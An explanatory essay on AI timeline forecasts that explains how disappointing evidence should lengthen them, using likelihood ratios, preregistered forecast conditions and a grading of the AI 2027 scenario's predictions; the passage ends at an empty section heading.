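# Evidence That Would Lengthen AI Timelines

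## What a timeline forecast says and what can count against it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. These forecasts have changed a lot in a few years, mostly towards earlier dates. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) at about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports these figures and adds that Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

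Individual forecasters sometimes push their timelines later. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly in that year. At the start of 2025, he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives his date a year later as December 2030. He has since moved it earlier again. Some of the frequent disappointing news about AI should push a forecast later, but how far depends first on what the forecast claimed.

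### A forecast is a spread of dates

A timeline is better stated as a probability for each year than as a single year. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, shows why. When Ord wrote in 2026, the most likely year in that forecast (the mode) was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median, the date by which such AI is as likely as not to exist, was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

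Most published timelines have this lopsided shape. Probability climbs quickly to a peak and then declines over decades, so the median falls some years after the mode and the tail of late dates is heavy. Kokotajlo's curve put almost a quarter of the probability after January 2037. If 2028 ends without AI of this kind, that will be the outcome he thought more likely. Ord points out that most people nevertheless hear a named year as a deadline, and he expects complaints on that ground in 2027.

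Confusing the mode with the median can also exaggerate a delay. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2027, but his median had already slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said so at the time. In early 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported that he had pushed his date back. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old mode with a median or a model output from the new forecast. His median had moved later by about two and a half years, and measuring from the old mode overstates the delay by roughly a year.

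A timeline forecast can lengthen without new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of that change to modelling corrections than to new evidence. The previous model neglected diminishing returns in software research, and a bug made it overstate how much AI would speed up the work before coding was fully automated.

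Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government order to slow down would make the real date later without showing that such a forecast was wrong.

### Which milestone the news concerns

A forecast date means little until the forecaster names the event. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, and some reflects the delay between one company having an ability and the whole economy using it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

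The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though the engineers may still be useful. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. To get from AC to SAR, AI has to acquire research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of intellectual work. The group's working test for TED-AI is whether it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

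The same news can move one of these dates without moving another. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives reasons that are almost all about coding, above all faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

A bigger surprise followed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its Claude models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Many readers took this as a sign that superintelligence was near. Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) replied that the finding concerns the automation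 of AI research and has no bearing on the further step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often think this step will depend on gathering data in fields outside AI research, which METR's assessment did not cover.

Evidence of slower progress can also affect some milestones more than others. If AI kept doing badly in fields where data are scarce and answers are hard to check, the forecast for TED-AI would move later, while the forecast for AC would stay about the same. A shortage of computing power for experiments would most affect the step from AC to SAR, because faster coding is of limited help to a team waiting for chips to run its code.

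Delays to the early milestones tend to carry forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI and would have a TED-AI soon afterwards. On that view, any delay to SAR delays TED-AI by about as much. Tadepalli objects to treating evidence about the first step as evidence about the second.

### From money to revenue and back

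Disappointing news can also affect different stages of the process that produces AI. Companies spend money on data centres and chips, which supply the computing power to train models. The models have to perform reliably before people trust them with serious work. That use brings in revenue, which persuades investors to fund the next, larger round. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, expresses this loop in equations. Investment adds to the stock of computing power, computing power determines which tasks AI can take over, and the extra output pays for further investment. Epoch AI recommends the model for the general direction of effects and considers its exact numbers much less reliable.

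| Link in the chain | Disappointing news that enters here | What it affects next |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending cuts, cautious guidance from large cloud companies | Data centres not yet begun |
| Data centres and chips | Cancelled or late sites, shortages of electricity | Computing power in later years |
| Computing power | Slower growth in the capacity of chips sold | Size of training runs, number of experiments |
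| Trained models | A weak training run, a missed date, a long quiet period, a stalled benchmark | Ability itself |
| Reliable performance | Invented facts, success on one try and failure on the next | How much work people can hand over |
| Use | Failed company projects, trials that find no gain in productivity | Revenue, and the pace of AI research if the users are AI developers |
| Revenue | Weak sales, slow growth | Money for the next round |

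News from the middle of the chain is the best evidence of what AI can do now. Changes in spending affect AI models only after a delay. As computing projects get larger, the time between starting one and releasing a product gets longer, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A spending cut this quarter is therefore weak evidence about next quarter's models, most of which will run on equipment that companies have already paid for, but it may be good evidence about models two or three years later.

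Weak revenue takes even longer to affect AI's abilities, because it first has to change investors' decisions, but it matters more as the sums invested rise. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on current trends that year's largest models will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes sense only if AI can automate a significant share of economic work. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace much beyond 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in the computing power for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) would take until about 2050.

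However, models that help researchers write code and run experiments speed up the development of the next models, and they can do so before any new data centre opens. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than additional computing power does. If that is right, a slowdown in construction would slow progress by less than the drop in spending suggests, and evidence on whether AI helps AI developers deserves more weight than its place near the bottom of the table implies.

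### How much a piece of news should count

Suppose a reader considers just two possibilities, slow progress and fast progress, and gives slow progress a 25% chance. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 3. Now some disappointing news arrives. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio: how probable the news is if progress is slow, divided by how probable it is if progress is fast. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

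odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

If the news is twice as probable under slow progress as under fast progress, the likelihood ratio is 2, and odds of 1 to 3 on slow progress become 2 to 3. The reader's probability of slow progress rises from 25% to 40%, but they still think fast progress is more likely.

How far news should shift a forecast toward slow progress depends on the ratio of its probability under slow progress to its probability under fast progress, not on the size of the headline. News with a 60% chance under slow progress and a 30% chance under fast progress has a ratio of 2, and so does news with chances of 10% and 5%. News with a 90% chance under both has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however bleak it sounds. Disappointing news is evidence of slow progress only to the extent that it was less likely under fast progress. When an event fits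 a slowdown, people easily forget to ask how likely it was under fast progress.

A few years of flat productivity statistics don't rule out a transformative technology. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so flat statistics today would be somewhat stronger evidence against AI being transformative, though probably still not strong evidence.

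Two people can make identical predictions about next year's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive. People with longer timelines do predict slower benchmark gains on average, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points to an exception in Ege Erdil, who expects the full automation of remote work to take decades. A central difference between him and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. A result that both expected has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it does little to settle their dispute.

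"Slow" and "fast" must also be defined before anyone can calculate the ratio. "Slow" might mean no Automated Coder before 2032, or no TED-AI before 2040, and the same news can have a ratio of 2 for one question and 1 for the other. The probabilities used in the ratio are usually judgements. Writing them down lets a critic see which one to dispute, though it does not make them accurate.

### The starting point in December 2026

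Most indicators now point to rapid progress. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, but the margins are wide. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slower than in the surge of 2023. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times at the time of writing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead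 and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, while Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below one half.

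## Stating in advance what would lengthen a forecast

Forecasters judge a likelihood ratio most honestly before the news arrives. After a new model disappoints, people with short timelines can easily decide that this was always likely, and people with long timelines can decide that it settles the matter. Scientists guard against this with preregistration, publishing the test and the prediction before they collect the data. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, defends such norms in *Science and speculation* (2026). She thinks people will never agree on their starting probabilities, but a careful process can at least show them where the very large likelihood ratios are.

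### What makes a condition usable

A forecaster who wants to be held to a condition has to name a measurement, a threshold, a date and the size of the update. "I will lengthen my timeline if progress stalls" includes none of these. "I will lengthen it if METR's longest reported time horizon is under 15 hours on 31 December 2026" still leaves out the size of the update, so two people could agree that 14 hours was disappointing and then move their medians by very different amounts, one by three months and the other by ten years.

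The condition also needs a rule for what to do if the measurement fails. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make open-source developers slightly slower. Cotra recounts that when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they were afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI. Anyone who had promised to lengthen their timeline if the second trial also found no gain would have had no clear result to use.

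Even a revenue forecast can be hard to score. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion. She later heard that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth multiple to that baseline gives about $24 billion, so a good part of her apparent error may have come from the baseline. Setting a rule in advance would have avoided the confusion, for example to use the same source for both dates and restate the forecast if that source revises its figures.

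### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

The clearest published example that includes a slower-than-expected outcome is a set of forecasts Cotra made on 14 January 2026. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile for the true horizon was probably around 40 hours, though she expected METR to be unable to measure a horizon that long accurately.

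The 20th percentile is the useful number here because a result below it would indicate surprisingly slow progress. Reaching 15 hours by December required the time horizon to double about every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. Reaching 24 hours required it to double about every five months, and reaching 40 hours, every four months or slightly less. A result below 15 hours would therefore have been evidence against the suggestion that growth had recently sped up.

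Cotra also gave low-end forecasts for other measures. Her 20th percentile for the annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $60 billion, roughly double the previous year's figure. She also listed five tasks that AI could not yet do but probably would by the end of the year, including organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She gave each about an 80% chance. If the tasks were independent, the chance of AI failing at three or more would be about 6%. The true chance is likely to be higher because the tasks are probably not independent, but three failures would still have been well below her expectations.

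Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Anthropic released the previous version. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate was still below her slow-side threshold, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Other evidence persuaded her more. METR's test set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. With ten months still to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour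 tasks.

By then the measurement was close to failing, because METR had few very long tasks and Cotra doubted her colleagues could write enough hard ones to keep up. She also wondered whether the time horizon still means much for work that lasts several weeks. Teams usually split a month-long project into smaller pieces, so an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much larger projects if it kept good records.

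Cotra's forecasts had a measurement, a threshold, a date and at least a warning that METR would need new tasks, but Cotra did not say how much a surprise would change her timelines. A reader who saw a year-end figure of 12 hours would have known that she was surprised, but not how much later she would then expect AI to match top human experts.

### Predictions that both sides share

Taylor Lunt, a programmer who thinks *AI 2027* is far too aggressive, published a long list of predictions for the end of 2027 in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). Lunt expects that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, substantially speed up software projects, or meaningfully improve itself. Lunt argues that language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at the unconscious search that produces original ideas, and that more training will not fix this.

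Some of the predictions are easy to check, such as the prediction that nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027. Others are harder to check, such as the prediction that people will broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models.

The list's main weakness as a test is that the *AI 2027* team expected much of it too. Eli Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the predictions in his median case, and that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he gave about an 80% chance to slower progress than in the scenario. If Lunt was nearly certain of slower progress, the likelihood ratio between their views is about 1.25, so seeing slower progress would only slightly favor Lunt's view. They disagree mainly about later years. When Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a median for superhuman coders, Lunt said 2050 but called the figure essentially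 worthless. Kokotajlo thought such coders would probably arrive within about five years.

Lunt's predictions would be much more informative if they failed. If AI outperforms most coders by the end of 2027, that will be strong evidence against the view that this should take at least another decade.

A more organised attempt failed for the same reason. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop with Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. That essay argues that AI will spread gradually, much as electricity and the internet did. The participants looked for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a statement by both camps, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

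Both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores should therefore not change the sceptics' minds, and continued failure at this task should do little to lengthen the other camp's timelines.

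The two camps said they were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures, but the statement does not contain any. It also does not specify what observable evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's view, a question a reader rightly raised in the comments.

### What would change particular minds

Narayanan was more specific in a conversation with Cotra, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. He accepted that several observations would count against this, including AI that learns from games and then does well at open-ended work, and an agent that could plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He also said that he would substantially change his views if AI companies began to defer to their own systems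 across broad areas such as purchasing and team leadership. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he has also named a condition with a date, which is a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

These are conditions for shortening a timeline, but each implies a condition for lengthening one. Suppose a forecaster thinks such an assistant has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. Its arrival would be eight times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. Its absence would be about 1.6 times as likely under slow progress (95%) as under fast progress (60%). Treating its arrival as decisive and its absence as meaningless is therefore an arithmetic error. Absence is usually weaker evidence than arrival, though, because most striking achievements are unlikely in any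 given year.

Short-timeline forecasters have also said what would lengthen their timelines, though often loosely. In the 2025 debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski defended a roughly 60% probability of superintelligence by 2030. He said his probability for each later year would drop sharply if it had not arrived by then, partly because he expects the rapid growth in spending on computing power to end around that time, or sooner if investors lose confidence. He added that if no "crazy stuff" had happened by 2030, that would be evidence against the current approach to AI, and stronger evidence the more confident he had been.

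Invented figures can illustrate this last step. Suppose Demski gives a 70% chance that current methods can produce superintelligence, and an 85% chance that they will do so by 2030 if they can. Together these give about a 60% chance that current methods will produce superintelligence by 2030. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, then by Bayes' rule his 70% should fall to about 26%. If he had given current methods only a 50% chance of succeeding by 2030, assuming they can succeed at all, his 70% should fall only to about 54%.

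His opponent, who writes as TsviBT, asked why the probability should be so concentrated. If the missing piece might be a small adjustment, a large one or several new ideas, the chance should be spread more smoothly over the years. On the simplest version of that view, each year has the same 10% chance of success, and an uneventful year doesn't change the chance for the next. Demski's position is easier to test because what happens by 2030 could show that he was wrong. But for the test to be fair, he would have to define a threshold for "crazy stuff" before that year.

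### Why forecasters rarely do this

Many forecasters publish probabilities with dates, and some name achievements that would impress them, but far fewer say how much those achievements would change their forecasts. Explanations after the fact are easier to find. Unlike most forecasters, the AI Futures Project explains its reasons each time it moves its dates, but only when it publishes the new forecast. One LessWrong critic of short timelines has since added a note to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* admitting that the post seems to have been wrong.

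People with short timelines usually give dates and numbers for AI itself, but do not always say what should happen before then. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6% and says that intermediate predictions from the company would have helped. Without them, outsiders have little to check until shortly before the predicted date.

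People with long timelines more often name abilities that AI lacks, sometimes without a deadline, but they also make dated predictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, publishes a list of predictions every year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Many people with short timelines would also have bet against AGI in 2026, so being right about that year does little to support a much longer timeline. Ege Erdil's record is more useful because it includes misses. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he says that in a November 2023 debate he was too pessimistic about mathematics and the revenue of AI companies.

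Forecasters are reluctant to say in advance what would lengthen their timelines partly because their milestones are hard to match to measurable results. The AI Futures Project used to base its forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) on METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. A forecaster who doesn't know this can still say which time horizon would be disappointing, but cannot easily say how many years it should add to the forecast.

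Others fear being held to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. A reader of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) asked its author, TsviBT, for one achievement that would shift their timelines. TsviBT answered that meeting people's standard for "specific" seemed frustrating, but later named three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years: produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, and match current performance with 1/300 of the training data.

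TsviBT raises a serious objection to benchmarks. They need short tasks with clear answers, which makes them a poor guide to general intelligence. When a reader challenged the definition in his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord similarly replied that an event that is easy to measure may not be the best one to forecast.

Specific forecasts also put the forecaster's reputation at risk. As Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), vague statements are more likely to turn out true, though detailed ones can be more valuable. Kokotajlo argues in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that people who debate abstractions such as "fast takeoff" often talk past each other, and that concrete stories would clear up some of the confusion. It is also hard for either side to learn much from being wrong unless its predictions are concrete.

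### When the measurement goes out of date

The best objection to stating conditions in advance is that AI changes too quickly for them. Cotra's main measurement was nearly exhausted within two months of her forecast. The AI Futures Project has replaced time horizon with measures of uplift and revenue. Some measures even shift because AI improves. Cotra's example is a proposal to track the share of live issues solved by AI instead of people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can solve one kind of issue, people will hand over all issues of that kind, and the ones left for people will be those AI cannot solve.

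Forecasters have good reason to set conditions that expire soon and to decide in advance what to record if a test stops working. If models solve nearly all of the test, the forecaster should record that as evidence of fast progress, since the test would probably still work if progress were slow. If the test stops working because nobody funds new tasks or because participants drop out, the forecaster should record no result. A forecaster who wants to change measures can announce the new one before seeing its first result and keep reporting the old one alongside it for as long as possible.

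Narayanan instead proposes comparing whole worldviews against many indicators and using human judgement to decide which fits better. This protects against a single bad proxy, but it also gives people more room to favour the indicators that suit them, so they should choose the indicators and their rough weights in advance.

When an unforeseen development makes a condition plainly irrelevant, the forecaster should set it aside and publicly explain why. Preregistration similarly allows scientists to depart from their plan if they disclose the change.

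### A worked example

The sentence "I expect coding to be automated by 2029" first needs a milestone and a probability. In this example, it means a 50% chance of an AC by 31 December 2029. "Fast" means that an AC arrives by that date, and "slow" means that it does not. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements that a critic may want to change.

| Disappointing result | Date | Chance if slow | Chance if fast | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not | If the measurement breaks |
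|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's latest central estimate of the leading company's pace of improvement is no more than twice the old pace | 31 December 2027 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 | No new estimate during 2027: no update |
| Combined monthly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is less than double that of June 2027 | 30 June 2028 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 | A company merges or stops reporting: drop it from both months |
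| The best AI completes under 80% of a private set of month-long software projects to a standard the projects' maintainers accept | 31 December 2028 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 | No outside evaluator builds the set: no update |

The third result has the highest ratio because it is closest to the milestone. An AI company would be unlikely to prefer AI to its whole engineering staff a year after the best AI was still failing at a fifth of such projects. Revenue is less directly related to the milestone, and could be lower than expected even if AI were advancing quickly, because prices fell or companies kept their best models for their own research.

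If the first result happens, the odds on slow progress rise from 1:1 to 2.5:1, and the chance of an AC by the end of 2029 falls from 50% to about 29%. If it does not happen, the chance rises to about 62%. The third result alone would cut the chance from 50% to about 17%. The forecaster should not simply multiply the three ratios, because weaker models would also tend to bring in less revenue. If a government orders AI companies to slow down before one of these dates, the remaining conditions lapse, unless the original forecast was meant to include deliberate slowdowns.

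## What a missed date can and cannot show

Many forecasters give only a year, with no intermediate conditions. If that year ends without the event, critics tend to treat the forecast as refuted, and the forecaster tends to reply that it was only a probability. How far each is right depends on the probabilities the forecaster gave.

### When the year ends without the event

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027, 25% for 2028 to 2030, and 25% for later or never. The median is the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without a SAR, the forecaster has to double the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The chance for 2028 to 2030 becomes 50%, and the median moves three years, to the end of 2030, even though the forecaster has learned only that no SAR arrived by the end of 2027.

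Part of this move should come before the deadline. If the forecaster had split the first 50% evenly between 2026 and 2027, an uneventful 2026 would push the median to the middle of 2029. Anyone whose median is still the end of 2027 at that point needs other evidence of fast progress.

How much the miss should reduce trust in the forecaster is a separate question, and the answer depends on the probabilities that the forecaster and any rival gave. If a rival gave only a 10% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, the miss had a 90% chance on the rival's view and a 50% chance on the forecaster's, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the rival's view 64%, a modest shift. A SAR in 2027 would have favoured the forecaster by 5 to 1. If the forecaster had given 95% instead of 50%, the miss would have favoured the rival by 18 to 1.

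The two effects combine in a reader's estimate. Suppose the rival also gave 10% to 2028–2030 and 80% to later or never. Before the miss, a reader who trusted both forecasts equally would have put the chance of a SAR by the end of 2030 at 47.5%. Afterwards, the reader would put it at 25%, because two likely years have passed without one and the more pessimistic forecast now gets more weight.

### Testing a short forecast before its window closes

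An outsider can start checking Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 early. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in a post for Redwood Research, and set the start of July 2027 as the point of clear failure. If the prediction is right, AI should by then be able to automate AI research, most remote scientific work at a given company and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

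Greenblatt did not want to wait that long, so he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length to fit that date, which gave him milestones for 2026. In this compressed timeline, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and it would fully automate their work by December. Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the compressed timeline.

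The evidence since then fits neither path well. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about 4 times faster, which, taken at face value, beats the June milestone. But coding is only part of research engineering, and staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project, which reports the survey, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate in August as 2 times, roughly what the compressed timeline required in March. Greenblatt's expectations were too low in at least one respect. He had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times longer than METR's when the results were easy to check, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the figure at about 20 times.

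Greenblatt reconstructed the milestones himself, and Anthropic never agreed to them. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so missed milestones would count against a smooth path to powerful AI in early 2027 but would be weaker evidence against a sudden breakthrough.

It is also unclear how confident Anthropic was. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but told the US government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumes Anthropic meant about 50%. A miss would then be 1.9 times as likely under his own forecast of 6% as under Anthropic's. If Anthropic meant 25%, a miss would be only 1.25 times as likely under his. He argues that people shouldn't change their views too much over a single missed forecast of 50%, but that its proponents should admit the miss and say what they now expect.

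### Grading the path of AI 2027

A detailed scenario is easier to check early because it states in advance what should happen along the way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Early the next year, two of the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), giving each measurable prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1x means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5x means that it moved half as fast, as when a quantity took a year to double instead of the predicted six months.

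| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Two versions of the predicted curve | 1.04x or 0.66x, depending on the curve |

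Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on several choices, including which curve the time horizon is compared with. The graph that the group originally published with its forecast contained an error. Using the same METR measurements, progress was running at 0.66x the pace of the erroneous curve, but slightly ahead of a typical run of the actual model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027.

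AI's uplift to software research at AI companies scored poorly for a different reason. *AI 2027* came out before METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed developers down, and it assumed too much uplift at the start. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that uplift had only reached about the level it had originally assumed for April. Uplift had still grown significantly over the year, as the group explained to a reader. The forecast was wrong about the starting level, but the multiplier makes that error look like very slow growth.

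The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping them into categories first, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58% to 66%. To illustrate the gap, suppose the seven computing predictions score 1x and the other eight, two in each of four categories, score 0.5x. The average of all 15 is then 73%, while the average of the five categories is 60%. The group reasonably preferred the lower, category-based figure because it thinks computing power is less central to the pace of AI than what AI can do.

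In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the grade to roughly 70–90%, again depending on the metrics and the averaging. But it had also changed the list of predictions. The group removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data, and graded public and internal uplift separately. Dropping the poor SWE-bench result would by itself raise the grade, whereas dropping computing predictions that were on pace could lower it. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore reflect the changed list rather than an acceleration. The group did keep its worst prediction, about how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey, though it wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure.

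The scenario's descriptive predictions are harder to score. The group judged most of them on pace, but some were easy to get right, and one long passage about how companies train models was already true on publication day. Other predictions were clearly wrong. The leading American company seemed to be at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, but it had not done so by August 2026.

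*Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict. This method is cruder than using a multiplier, but it does not turn a wrong claim about the future of open-source models into a percentage of speed.

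### From a pace to a date

Dividing the scenario's timing by the pace multiplier gives a date. In *AI 2027*, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up the year 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become about 32, so the run would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project estimates that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The difference between 60% and 75% is smaller than the uncertainty about averaging, but it shifts the date by more than half a year.

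The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant, which nobody involved believes. In February, the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for this slowdown moved the run to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI's help with AI research speeds progress up, and by November it seemed to be arriving early. Drawing on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

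The overall grade had provided little warning because it averaged AI's contribution to research with measures such as valuations and survey results. The rest of the scenario depends on AI's contribution to research, so if that contribution had not appeared, a grade of 90% on everything else would have been weak evidence for a takeoff in 2027.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) was an early check on whether AI companies were putting their resources into speeding up their own research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had co-written the scenario's timeline forecast but expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer than its co-authors did. It found that only Anthropic was heavily focused on speeding up its own research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products, and it counted this as light evidence for a slower takeoff. This was the right thing to check,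 although one company was enough for METR to find a large acceleration a year later.

Even if the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 earn a good grade, that is limited evidence for what comes next, because many people who reject its ending expected much the same results in those years. The group guessed in February that, even by the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

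### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

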